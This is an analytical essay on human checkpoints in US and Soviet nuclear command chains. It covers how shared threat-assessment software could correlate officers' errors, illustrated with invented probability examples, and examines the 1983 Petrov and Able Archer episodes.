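# Human checkpoints in nuclear command chains and what automation does to them

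## Who stands between a warning, a leader and a launch

Nuclear command and control is the set of arrangements through which a country's leader learns of an attack and orders the use of nuclear weapons. Specialists call the people, procedures and equipment involved NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. The American version consists of some 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). These systems support the president, who alone can order nuclear use. That sole authority has been written policy since 1948, according to Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025).

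The president alone decides whether to launch, but many others handle the warning before that decision and the order after it. Analysts judge whether a signal is a missile, and duty officers judge whether to wake anyone. If the president orders a launch, staff officers turn the order into a coded message, and crews in missile fields and submarines act on it. Each of these posts is a checkpoint if the person in it can question, delay, stop or refuse what comes through. The president's right to order a launch is the final authority, and a country can keep that authority while losing its checkpoints.

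American doctrine requires that nuclear weapons always work when the president orders their use and never go off otherwise. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of how the United States is modernising NC3, gives the official names for these requirements as positive control and negative control, respectively. A checkpoint strengthens negative control, but every minute it takes weakens positive control.

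People in these posts can do four different things, which the phrase "human in the loop" does not distinguish. They can question a warning or an order by saying that the data look wrong or asking what the order is for. They can delay by waiting for another sensor or asking for the message to be repeated. They can refuse to do their own part. They can also withhold the weapon by keeping something the launch physically needs, such as a code, a key or the warhead. If someone only refuses, a replacement can do their part, but the replacement cannot launch without an item that has been withheld.

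### The warning on its way up

When a missile leaves its silo, infrared satellites detect the heat of its engines almost at once and pass the data to ground stations. According to Knight-Boyle, the stations send the processed data to three places: NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attack on North America; Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the US nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center, the war room in the Pentagon.

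The work at the consoles is unusually well documented because STRATCOM released a redacted copy of its 2011 instruction on missile warning after a freedom of information request. Hayes (2026), a different author from Hays, examines it point by point in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* and warns that newer rules may have replaced parts of it. The instruction divides the work into detection, or picking out a launch from noise such as aurora or solar glare; discrimination, or determining whether the launch threatens anything the United States protects; and notification of the command centres. Operators can tune each of these. A more sensitive setting misses fewer launches but produces more false reports, and the drafters concede that the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated".

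The right balance between speed and false reports depends on what is at stake. For short-range missiles aimed at forces in a region, commanders have knowingly accepted more false reports in exchange for speed. For an attack on North America, the instruction requires unambiguous warning. The same satellites feed both systems, so a fault in them could affect both.

The main technical protection against a false alarm is to look for the missile with two physically different kinds of sensor, infrared and radar. Radar can't detect the missile until it climbs above the radar's horizon, so confirmation by radar adds minutes. Hays thinks satellite data alone might be enough to wake the president.

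On paper, the analyst at the first post has little discretion. Under the rules for regional warning, sending a report that doesn't meet the release criteria counts as a false report, and withholding one that does counts as a "mission failure". The rules also require two separate actions to send a message, such as pressing the release button twice. The same person performs both actions, which guards against accidental presses, and the site commander may waive this requirement in a crisis.

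In practice the analyst's doubt carries weight, because the report goes up with a judgment of confidence attached. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who reported a satellite alarm as false in 1983, held a post at this first level, in the command centre of his country's early-warning satellites. At NORAD a team correlates the sensor reports and makes a recommendation, and the NORAD commander has the formal job of validating the event. Teams at NORAD and STRATCOM each give their commander an initial assessment. Whether the president hears of it depends on how confident they are, whether other intelligence fits, and whether the country is already in a crisis. (The last condition is worth noticing. The same ambiguous signal travels further in a bad week.)

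The duty officer in charge of the Pentagon war room comes next, along with a series of conference calls. Robert Kehler, a retired general who commanded STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that the process is graduated and works "from the bottom up". Advisers first try to confirm what is happening, then more senior people join, and the president joins last if the matter warrants it. Nobody in this sequence has the authority to veto a warning, and nobody can easily withhold one, because the data go to three centres in parallel. But if they all dismiss a warning, the president may never hear about it, so together they come close to having the power to stop it. In a massive surprise attack, the graduated process would break down, and the duty officer or the STRATCOM commander would probably bring in the president at once.

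### The minutes available

According to the Congressional Research Service's brief on launch authority, a long-range missile from Russian territory takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine closer in might take half that. Launch on warning means launching after detecting the attacking missiles but before they land, in order to use weapons and command posts that the attack would otherwise destroy. Detection, assessment, the conference calls, the decision, the order and the launch must all fit inside the flight time, and some analysts estimate that the president would get less than ten minutes of it. If that estimate assumes a 30-minute flight, the other steps take more than 20 minutes in total, which is too long for a 15-minute attack from the sea unless people overlap or skip some of them.

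Any delay in passing a warning up the chain leaves the president less time to decide. If a duty officer waits three more minutes for radar data, the president has seven minutes instead of ten.

No rule obliges a president to launch on warning. Missiles on submarines might well survive an attack, and bombers can leave their bases early, so waiting is possible. Washington keeps its intentions vague on purpose: Hays lists launching on confirmed warning, launching after the first detonations, and riding out the whole attack, and says that the war plans contain elements of each. (Usage is untidy here. Hays reserves "launch under attack" for the second of these, while other writers use the phrase for launching before most of the warheads arrive.)

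Critics of the option point out that the United States received false warnings several times during the Cold War, and that a president who could not launch quickly would have to wait for better information. Defenders answer, in the Congressional Research Service's summary, that a president can already wait and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. That answer is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the checkpoints, because a president knows that a signal is ambiguous only if somebody further down the chain has noticed and said so.

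### The order on its way down

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, distinguishes cases in which the military wakes the president from cases in which the president wakes the military. In the second kind there is no warning to assess, so none of the steps described so far apply, and the only remaining checkpoints are the advisers and the people who carry out orders.

The president chooses from prepared strike options, or asks for a new one if there is time, and proves his identity with codes from a card he carries. Advisers may question him, or try to slow the process by asking for clarification, but they have no vote. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch, not the chain of command. His role was to help authenticate the order and ensure that the president was fully informed.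 The order may even bypass the STRATCOM commander. *Trump era sparks new debate about nuclear war authority* (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, 2017) cites Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, as saying that a president can send it directly to the Pentagon war room.

The war room then produces an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order, and transmits it over several radio and satellite routes at once. Launch crews in the missile fields and officers on submarines compare it with sealed codes they already hold. If the codes match, the order is genuine and they proceed. The message does not include reasons for the strike, and the procedure has no step for considering whether the strike is wise.

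STRATCOM measures its own performance partly by the probability that crews will receive a valid message and "perform all necessary actions to commit a nuclear weapon when directed", according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. A crew that refused on principle would presumably lower that probability, just as a broken radio would.

The crews also work under the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to each confirm and act before anything happens. Procedures divide the knowledge so that neither could do the critical steps alone. These safeguards are a strong defence against one person who is mad, bribed or mistaken. They do much less against a genuine order that should never have been given, though either officer can at least delay it by not acting. But higher command can bypass a crew that does not act, since an airborne command post can launch the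 land-based Minuteman missiles remotely.

The permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a warhead unusable until a code arrives from higher authority. Hays says that most US nuclear weapons have one, that modern details are secret, and that its designers meant it to slow the process down. The lock stops the crew from using the weapon without the code, which is thought to arrive with the order, so it gives the crew no added power to block a launch. The only subordinates who could withhold a weapon from the president are those who store the warhead or pass on the code, and the American system gives none of them the right to defy a valid order.

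After that the weapons differ. A commander can recall a bomber in flight, but nobody can disable a ballistic missile once it has gone.

The Soviet and Russian chain has the same broad structure. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) groups Russia with the United States as a vast Cold War system under a single decision-maker. The clearest difference is that the General Staff, the central planning body of the armed forces, both receives the warning and transmits the order. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff are also usually described as having their own nuclear briefcases. Outside analysts disagree on whether the president needs either of them, so it is unsafe to count the extra briefcases as vetoes.

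### What refusing amounts to

No American subordinate holds a formal veto over a valid presidential order, but military law obliges officers to disobey an illegal one. An order to use nuclear weapons must meet the ordinary tests of necessity, proportionality and distinction between soldiers and civilians. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee discussed how far these legal limits constrain a president in November 2017, at the first congressional hearing on nuclear launch authority since 1976, published as *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017).

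Asked whether the head of STRATCOM could turn down an order that failed those tests, Kehler said yes, and added that it would lead to a "very difficult conversation", as PBS reported in *Ex general says nuclear launch order can be refused*. He also said that the process for deciding that an order is illegal is unclear, according to The Hill's *Retired general says officers can refuse nuclear strike order, but process murky*. Feaver put his weight on the weaker powers. A president starting a war out of the blue would need many people to cooperate, he said in testimony that The Washington Times (2017) quoted, and their questions would slow him down. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, was blunter about a commander who went on resisting: the president could get a new commander, or a new secretary of defence, as he told the Associated Press in a report carried by CBN, in *Should the President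 Have Unchecked Authority to Start a Nuclear War?*

These statements are more compatible than they sound. Refusal by a senior commander delays the order and forces an argument, and the Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about legality would more often lead to consultation and a changed order than to outright refusal. Refusal is also harder to justify when the president picks a prepared strike option, because lawyers helped draw it up and the order therefore looks lawful. A launch crew is bound by the same law as the general but has little more than a coded message on which to base an objection.

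### Permission given in advance

A leader can also predelegate the decision, which means authorizing a subordinate commander before any crisis to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. The commander, who would otherwise be a checkpoint, then makes the decision, and nobody above them checks whether the warning is sound.

President Eisenhower gave such instructions in the 1950s, but only for major attacks when there was no time or way to reach him. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, warned that a commander who could not reach Kennedy might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in place. Until President Johnson revised them in 1968, standing orders also called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. According to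 Knight-Boyle, the last formal predelegation ended in 1992, when NORAD's commander lost a tightly restricted authority to use low-yield weapons in air defence. Submarine crews were still technically able to launch without contact with higher command until the Navy finished fitting coded control devices in 1997.

The ending may not have been complete. Hays writes that a senior officer aboard the airborne command post can direct nuclear operations if the ground centres fail, under classified procedures for the "devolution" of command. That may mean only that the officer serves whichever lawful successor to the president is still alive, but this is not clear from the public record.

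### Two claims about machines in the chain

The claim to be tested is that a leader can keep final authority while the independent judgments beneath it disappear. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan (2025) makes a version of it in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Governments have begun to agree that AI must not authorise a launch, but he considers that the easier part of the problem. He worries more about software in the intelligence, surveillance and decision-support systems around the nuclear chain, which could give leaders false confidence in what they see, perhaps without their knowing that software had shaped it. He also raises automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence, which he expects to be worst under stress and time pressure.

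Suppose that, in the chain described above, teams at NORAD, STRATCOM and the Pentagon all come to rely on one program that merges the sensor data and rates the threat. The organisation chart would look the same, and the president would still hear three reports of high confidence and make the decision, but all three reports would repeat the program's single judgment.

A counterargument is that people in the chain also cause errors, which machines may reduce. The 2011 warning instruction sets out procedures for reports sent in error, launches that an operator failed to report, single missiles reported twice and misclassified missiles. Saltini and colleagues expect AI that combines data from many sensors to cut false positives and confirm real threats faster. Hays adds that clearer warning from well-designed software would leave time for longer, larger conferences, so automation at the bottom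 of the chain could strengthen human judgment at the top. The chain was also never purely human. Radar networks in the 1950s already used automatic processing to pick possible missiles out of clutter, because unaided operators could not.

Both claims could be true. Better software might produce far fewer false alarms, but people at every post might accept the few that remain because they all rely on the same output. Which effect is larger depends a good deal on how often people in these posts have caught errors the equipment missed, and how often they have made their own.

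## What theory says about several checks in a row

The simplest model of a chain of checkpoints multiplies together the probabilities that each one fails. In this model, false alarms arise r times a year, and n people in turn must each pass an alarm before it can lead to a launch. If each person wrongly passes a false alarm with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one person's mistake makes the next person's no more likely, then mistaken launches happen r × pⁿ times a year.

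Three fairly unreliable people make a very reliable chain if their mistakes are independent. In an invented example, one serious false alarm arises each year and three people check it, each of whom passes 10% of false alarms. Mistaken launches would then average 1 × 0.1³, or 0.001 a year, which is one every thousand years. This leaves out the leader's own judgment and assumes that any alarm that gets past all three people leads to a launch. A fourth independent check of the same quality would lengthen the interval to ten thousand years.

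Aviation engineers calculate the same way. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) gives the example of a part that has a one in 10,000 chance of failing over some period. With an independent backup, the chance that both fail is one in 100 million. Laboratory tests can't demonstrate reliability that high, so engineers' confidence in the figure depends on multiplying the two probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent.

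### Three officers, one program

In a variation on this example, also with invented numbers, all three officers use the same threat-assessment software, which classifies 5% of false alarms as real attacks. Each officer passes a false alarm 80% of the time when the software classifies it as real, and 2% of the time when the software classifies it as false.

The chance that a given officer passes a false alarm falls from 10% to 5.9% (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.02). But the chance that all three pass it rises to about 2.6% (0.05 × 0.8³ + 0.95 × 0.02³). That is one mistaken launch every 39 years, about 25 times the earlier rate, and nearly all of the risk comes from the few cases in which the software is wrong.

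This is correlated error, in which several checkpoints make mistakes together because they share data, tools or assumptions. An inspector who tested the officers one at a time would miss it and conclude that the software had helped. But agreement among the officers is now weaker evidence that they are right. In the old chain, if the first officer wrongly passed an alarm, the second had a 90% chance of catching it. In the new chain, the second officer's chance is about 45%, and if that officer also passes the alarm, the third has only about a 21% chance of catching it.

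Adding more officers who use the same program hardly helps. It would take 18 of them to get back to the old rate of one mistaken launch in a thousand years. Three would be enough if the program wrongly endorsed about one false alarm in 500 instead of one in 20, so the example is not an argument against automation in general. Taking the program away from one officer also helps. That officer goes back to passing 10% of false alarms, which is more than with the program, but the joint rate falls from 0.026 to about 0.003.

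Engineers have met the same problem in hardware. Downer describes the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 in 1996, when the guidance computer produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down. Control passed to an identical backup computer, which shut down a few milliseconds later for the same reason. The rocket broke up 39 seconds into the flight.

Checkpoints that share no software can still share a cause of error, and in a nuclear chain the obvious candidate is the crisis itself. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's account of how NORAD weighed its evidence. NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, which was the general estimate of how likely an attack was at the time. Any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence warning.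 In a bad enough crisis, the intelligence already points to an attack, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce that warning. NORAD also worried that an unexplained sensor failure might be sabotage, and in a crisis it was prepared to count such a failure as a sign of attack.

### What the checks cost

The same multiplication applies to valid orders. If three people each pass a valid order with probability 0.95, it fails to get through about 14% of the time. A military that depends on the threat of retaliation would find that failure rate unacceptable.

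A checkpoint that can block a bad order can also block a good one. Peter Feaver called this conflict between positive and negative control the always/never problem, as Vipin Narang notes in a 2020 paper for the Institute for Security and Technology.

Economists have studied a general version of the problem. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz examine how an organisation's structure combines its members' errors in rejecting good projects and accepting bad ones. They compare hierarchies, where a project needs approval at every level, with polyarchies, where any one of several people can approve it. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but rejects more good ones. Their *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) adds committees, which approve a project if it gets a required number of votes.

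With the invented figures used so far (each person passes 10% of false alarms and 95% of genuine messages, independently), the three structures come out like this:

| Rule | A false alarm gets through | A genuine message gets through |
|---|---|---|
| All three must pass it | 0.1% | 86% |
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 99.3% |
| Any one of the three | 27% | 99.99% |

Real nuclear chains mix these structures. The two-person rule is a small hierarchy, because both officers must act. Warning data go to three American command centres in parallel. If one centre's confidence is enough to get the president on the phone, that part of the chain is closer to the bottom row, and extra people there make a false alarm more likely to reach the president. Launch crews also work in parallel, so one crew's refusal doesn't stop the others from firing and may not even prevent the launch of its own missiles.

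Delegating launch authority also moves a country towards the bottom row, because more people can then start a nuclear war on their own. In an essay for the Dutch research institute HCSS, Giles David Arceneaux argues that states which delegate early in a crisis endanger strategic stability for a similar reason.

In theory, enough people under the right voting rule could get both error rates in the table as low as anyone likes. Moore and Shannon proved that components with some capacity to perform can be arranged, in large enough numbers, into a completely reliable system. Sah (1991) explains that this does little for organisations because the result depends on an infinite number of components, which to an economist means an infinite cost. In a nuclear chain, checks also take time, and the missile's flight time limits how much is available.

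### Why an added check can disappoint

In the series model, an added check can do harm only if it changes the rate of false alarms or the behaviour of the people already there. Otherwise, three people pass no more false alarms than the best of them would alone, even if their errors are strongly correlated.

Charles Perrow, the sociologist who wrote *Normal Accidents*, thought that complex technology does this routinely when its parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and are so tightly coupled that one failure leads quickly to the next. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) recounts his conclusion about the Three Mile Island reactor accident that "the system caused the accident, not the operators". Backups add parts and therefore interactions. They also need a mechanism to decide which of them to rely on, and that mechanism often has no backup of its own. A 1993 report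 to the American aviation regulator, which Downer cites, called some of these mechanisms single points of failure that "just have to work correctly". Software that merges data from several sensors into one threat rating is a mechanism of this kind.

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to the American nuclear arsenal. *The Limits of Safety* documents close calls using formerly classified archives. Downer credits Sagan with finding that safety devices and backup systems in the missile-warning network had produced dangerous false indications. In the model's terms, this equipment was meant to lower p but had raised r.

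Sagan later wrote about redundancy among people in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about guards at nuclear sites. The design researcher Don Norman sets out the article's three mechanisms in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). Two of them are the shared cause and shirking, in which someone checks less carefully because they know that others have already checked and more will check later. Norman's example is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down, after more than 100 people had reviewed it. He suspects that having so many reviewers contributed to the failure, but nobody has counted the faults those reviewers did find.

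The remaining mechanism is overcompensation, where people take more risks because they believe the system has become safer. A nuclear command that trusted its filters might make its sensors more sensitive or keep more missiles ready to fire.

With the earlier figures, a careful officer working alone passes 10% of false alarms. Three officers would do no better than that only if shirking led each of them to pass 46%. Shirking can therefore waste most of the benefit of extra checks, but it has to be extreme to make them harmful. In the software example, correlated error wasted most of the benefit even though every officer had become more accurate.

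Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, made a similar point against Sagan's own arithmetic. In one of Sagan's illustrations, each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness, and the whole force becomes useless at six guards. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replaced the subtraction with multiplication, so that each extra guard leaves the others 85% as effective as before. The force then gets much better as it grows, and it eventually declines but never collapses. At 95%, it rises to nearly perfect and stays there. Bunn concluded that no public data exist on how strong these effects are, so nobody can tell from first principles which curve is right.

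*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated Sagan's hypotheses and supported two of them. Shared causes could make a security system worse as it grew, and shirking aggravated this, but overcompensation on its own did not make the system backfire. The result doesn't carry over directly to launch officers. Each new guard adds a way for the whole force to fail, because that guard may be a traitor who lets the attackers in, but requiring another officer's consent adds no new way to launch.

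Perrow and Sagan's opponents are the high-reliability theorists, organisation researchers who studied hazardous operations with few serious accidents. Understanding Society, drawing on Sagan's summary, reports that they think a well-designed organisation can make up for known human weaknesses. The features they look for include leaders who put safety first, several independent channels for communication and decision, constant training, and learning from near misses. In terms of the model, their reply is that a good organisation can lower both p and the correlation by training people to question information that seems to fit together neatly.

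That reply has force, but high-reliability theory fits nuclear warning badly in at least two ways. First, its proponents want the people closest to the problem to have authority. That is sensible for judging a sensor reading, but giving them authority to launch amounts to predelegation. Second, warning officers regularly see false alarms and have never seen a nuclear attack, so experience can teach them to dismiss alarms without teaching them which ones to take seriously. According to Downer, airlines once made this mistake when they trained pilots to treat signs that all four engines had failed as an instrument fault, because multiplying the engines' individual failure probabilities made a real failure of all four seem impossible. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean.

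Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also doubt that the high-reliability findings are much use for complex, high-risk systems. Close calls don't settle the dispute either, because a false alarm that somebody caught shows that the system both produced a dangerous error and stopped it.

### What models of inadvertent war assume about people

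An inadvertent nuclear war is one in which a country launches because it wrongly believes it is already under attack. Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly probability of such a war between the United States and Russia with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Their tree follows the American sequence of conferences for assessing a warning. A report from one kind of sensor prompts a Missile Display Conference, where operators investigate. If a second kind of sensor corroborates the report, a Threat Assessment Conference follows. If confidence is high at that stage, a Missile Attack Conference brings in the president.

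An ordinary false alarm in calm times leads to a mistaken launch only if it reaches a threat assessment, officers promote it to an attack conference, and the leader decides to launch. Barrett and colleagues multiply the rate of alarms that reach a threat assessment by the probabilities of the two later steps, then add up the results for different kinds of alarm and for calm and crisis. This is r × pⁿ with a different p at each step.

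Barrett and colleagues represent operators mainly by how long they take to resolve an alarm. In a crisis, an alarm from a single sensor counts as serious if nobody has resolved it before the time to decide runs out. They assume that resolving an alarm takes between one and six minutes on average, most likely 3.5, and that the chance of an alarm remaining unresolved falls exponentially over time. With an average of 3.5 minutes, about 56% of alarms would still be unresolved after two minutes and 6% after ten. For a missile from a nearby submarine, some of their estimates of the time available to decide are effectively zero.

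Barrett and colleagues use the officers' past decisions to estimate the probability that an officer will promote a false alarm. No false alarm is known to have reached a Missile Attack Conference in the United States, so they use a standard Bayesian formula for events that have not yet happened. If officers have handled n false alarms without promoting one, the formula gives an average probability of 1/(n + 2) that they will promote the next. Thirty such alarms would imply about 3%.

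There is almost no data on how likely a leader is to launch. The model's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) lists one relevant case in calm times, the Norwegian research rocket of 1995 that Russian warning systems took for a possible attack. With one case and no launch, the formula gives an average probability of one third that a leader launches. There are no cases for a crisis, so the model treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of one half. These averages reflect the lack of data and are not findings about presidents.

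The tree ends at the leader's decision. It has no branch for a general who stalls or a launch crew that refuses, so the estimate leaves out any chance that the checkpoints below the leader would stop a launch. Barrett and colleagues also assume that the variables are uncorrelated except where one step is explicitly conditional on another. This assumption matters less for estimates of past risk, because a promotion rate that comes from real alarms already includes whatever errors the teams of that time shared. But that rate can't be applied to teams that have since started to rely on common software.

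The resulting estimate has a mean of 2% a year, a median of 0.9%, and a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the mean falls to 1%. Martin Hellman had earlier put the risk of nuclear war from all causes at around 1% a year, but the similarity is weak confirmation because Barrett and colleagues used his estimate of how often crises occur. They advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to particular values.

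The comparisons between policies may be more useful. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%, because operators would have longer to resolve an alarm. In the model, cutting false alarms reduces the estimated risk by less than one would expect, because with fewer past alarms there is less evidence that officers reject them. In reality too, any technology that makes false alarms rare will leave fewer chances to find out how good the remaining human checks are.

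### The numbers nobody has

Calculations of this kind cannot supply the real value of p at any post or the real correlation between posts, and the absence of accidental nuclear war reveals little about either. Of the two invented chains described earlier, the independent one has a mistaken launch every thousand years on average, and the software-dependent one has a launch every 39. If each chain had one serious false alarm a year for 40 years, the independent chain would have a 96% chance of no mistaken launch, and the software-dependent chain would have a 35% chance. Ruling out the software-dependent chain at the usual 95% level of confidence would take about 116 false alarms without a launch.

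Exercises could give better figures, as Bunn proposed for guards, whose employers already stage mock attacks. To measure correlation, the organisers would have to send the same false alarms to every post at once, including some that the shared software gets wrong, and count how often everyone fails together. Bunn notes that guards know when a test is under way. Warning officers who knew would presumably be more sceptical than usual, and not telling them would carry its own risks. The remaining evidence is the historical record of real alarms and orders, which is short and depends heavily on the memories of the people who were there.

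## Two officers who held back in 1983

Two of the best-known witnesses in that record, both officers, advised restraint within six weeks of each other. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that American missiles were in flight, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. In early November, Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence general in West Germany, learned that Soviet aircraft had gone on alert and advised against raising the American alert in response. Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, and some come close to crediting Perroots with the same.

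### The night at Serpukhov-15

Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the command centre outside Moscow that ran the Oko early-warning satellites. The military had formally accepted the system only in December 1982, and seven satellites were working in September 1983 (Podvig 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). A computer determined whether the satellites' data showed a launch, and operators could also look at the picture from the sensors.

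It was a tense month. A Soviet jet had recently shot down a Korean airliner (WGBH, *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war*, 2017), and the United States was preparing to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000).

Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a red screen showed the word "launch". Petrov described the next few minutes in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). The computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". It then reported four more launches, and the message changed to "missile strike". No rule limited how long he could think, but he knew that every second he took left the leadership less time.

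The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. The operators watching for missiles saw none, but under the rules their observations were only supporting evidence, and the decision had to rest on the computer's output. Petrov phoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. When nothing had exploded about 23 minutes later, he knew he had been right.

Petrov's explanations vary from one interview to another. The journalist David Hoffman interviewed him in 2006 and reconstructed the night in *The Dead Hand*. Podvig draws three reasons from the account Petrov gave Hoffman: a surprise attack was unlikely even in that tense autumn, a real one would not consist of a few missiles, and the new system was known for false alarms. Petrov stressed to the BBC that the alert was suspiciously clean, because the target had supposedly passed 28 or 29 levels of checking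 and he doubted that was possible. He also said he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues, trained to obey orders, would have raised the alarm.

These reasons are compatible, but they are different kinds of judgment. The argument that a five-missile attack was unlikely depends on American strategy, which software that detects rocket engines doesn't take into account. The argument could also have been wrong, since a small first salvo aimed at command posts would have looked much the same. Petrov never claimed to have been sure. He put his confidence at "only 50/50" in an Associated Press interview published in the Los Angeles Times as *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015).

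Accounts also differ on whether he reported the alarm. The BBC article says near the top that he decided not to tell his superiors, and further down that he phoned headquarters about a malfunction. The phone call fits Podvig's account. The difference matters because an officer who suppresses a warning may be the only barrier to a launch, whereas reporting his doubts gives his superiors more evidence to weigh.

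Colonel General Yury Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile and space defence forces, published his memoirs in a Russian military journal in 1993. Podvig cites them as a source on the aftermath. A high-level commission reported to the defence minister and reportedly found that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting conditions. Petrov remembered a reprimand for mistakes in his logbook. Votintsev and Petrov described different levels of the organisation, but they agreed that the system was at fault.

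Votintsev also partly supports Petrov's distrust of the satellites. In his memoirs, reprinted by Pozdeev (2019) in *Зона ответственности* ("Area of Responsibility"), he wrote that engineers did not bring the space system up to its required performance until the mid-1980s.

### Who else could have stopped the alarm

Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, gives a strong version of the popular account. She writes that only Petrov's willingness to question the system averted catastrophe, and that another officer might well have trusted it. She uses the case to warn about automation bias. Her account holds only if nobody above Petrov could have caught the error and Soviet leaders were prepared to launch because of a satellite alarm, and Podvig disputes both conditions.

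The computer sent the alarm automatically, without Petrov's approval, to the command post of the early-warning army. The alarm apparently went on through the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces to the General Staff, and Petrov's assessment followed it up the same chain. Votintsev's memoirs are consistent with this. Writing about the system in general, not that night, he describes warnings going automatically to the supreme command's posts, where they appeared on a display called Krokus. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and Podvig finds no evidence that anyone there was preparing to treat this one as a real attack.

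Three command centres therefore had a chance to reject the alarm after Petrov's post. It is less clear how independent they were. If the officers there had only the computer's alert, Petrov's call was their first separate evidence that it was wrong. Ground radars would have provided further evidence within minutes, and they showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*.

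According to Podvig's reconstruction of Soviet procedure, radar confirmation would not have been enough for a launch. The duty officer at the General Staff would first have set up a conference call, which probably had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed to act, they would have issued a "preliminary command". In peacetime the system was physically unable to carry out a launch order until this command switched on the necessary links. The leaders would then have waited for nuclear detonations on Soviet territory before deciding whether to launch.

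The Soviet Union considered launch on warning in the late 1960s but rejected it because its radars could not detect missiles early enough and its planners were confident that many of their own missiles would survive an attack. In the early 1980s it began preparing to launch while an attack was under way, but only after detecting detonations. So if Petrov had confirmed the alarm and everyone above him had believed it, the most drastic likely result would have been a preliminary command.

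Issuing the command on a false alarm would still have been dangerous, because it also authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch if that post detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership and the General Staff. This would have removed one safeguard during the tense autumn of 1983.

Podvig's evidence is limited, as he acknowledges, because almost no Soviet documents on these incidents are available. He relies instead on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Contrary to Podvig, the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains government records, published a CIA study of Warsaw Pact military writings and takes it as proof that Moscow did have a launch-on-warning doctrine. But the passages it quotes describe striking first when NATO seemed about to use nuclear weapons, which is a different decision from launching in response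 to a satellite warning of five missiles.

In a post for his Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), Podvig called it "certain" that someone would have recognised the alarm as false. By 2025 he was calling it "likely", which is easier to defend. He accepts the facts in Hoffman's book, which he considers the best description of the night, and the praise for Petrov, who contradicted a computer whose designers were proud that it had taken the assessment out of human hands. But he disputes the claim that Petrov saved the world. Petrov seems to have doubted it too, saying in a 2004 interview quoted by Russia Matters that "foreigners tend to exaggerate my heroism".

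### Perroots and the Soviet air alert

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise ran from 2 to 11 November. It used new message formats and simulated moving up through several alert phases, according to a British intelligence summary published by the National Security Archive.

Perroots was then intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe. He set out what he knew, and when, in a January 1989 memo that the State Department printed in an appendix to its official history of the period. On the morning of 5 November he read a report that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had been on heightened alert since 2 November. One squadron in each regiment had orders to arm its aircraft and be ready within 30 minutes, which would mean at least 108 aircraft if the order applied to the whole force.

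His commander, General Billy Minter, had the authority to raise the alert level of the real American forces and asked whether he should. Perroots told him that the Soviet activity was probably a reaction to the exercise, that they would watch it carefully, and that there was too little evidence to justify a higher alert. Minter did not raise the alert level, and the Soviet aircraft later stood down.

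In December Perroots learned from a second report that another Soviet air army had been on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Soviet units had also stopped flying for a week, which the Americans had not noticed because a weekend and the 7 November holiday seemed to explain the lack of flights. Perroots wrote that he was "uncertain what advice I would have given" if he had known all this in November.

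Restraint in this case was partly due to ignorance. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviewed the episode in 1990, called his advice "fortuitous, if ill-informed". With more complete intelligence, he might have recommended the alert that he later feared could have been disastrous.

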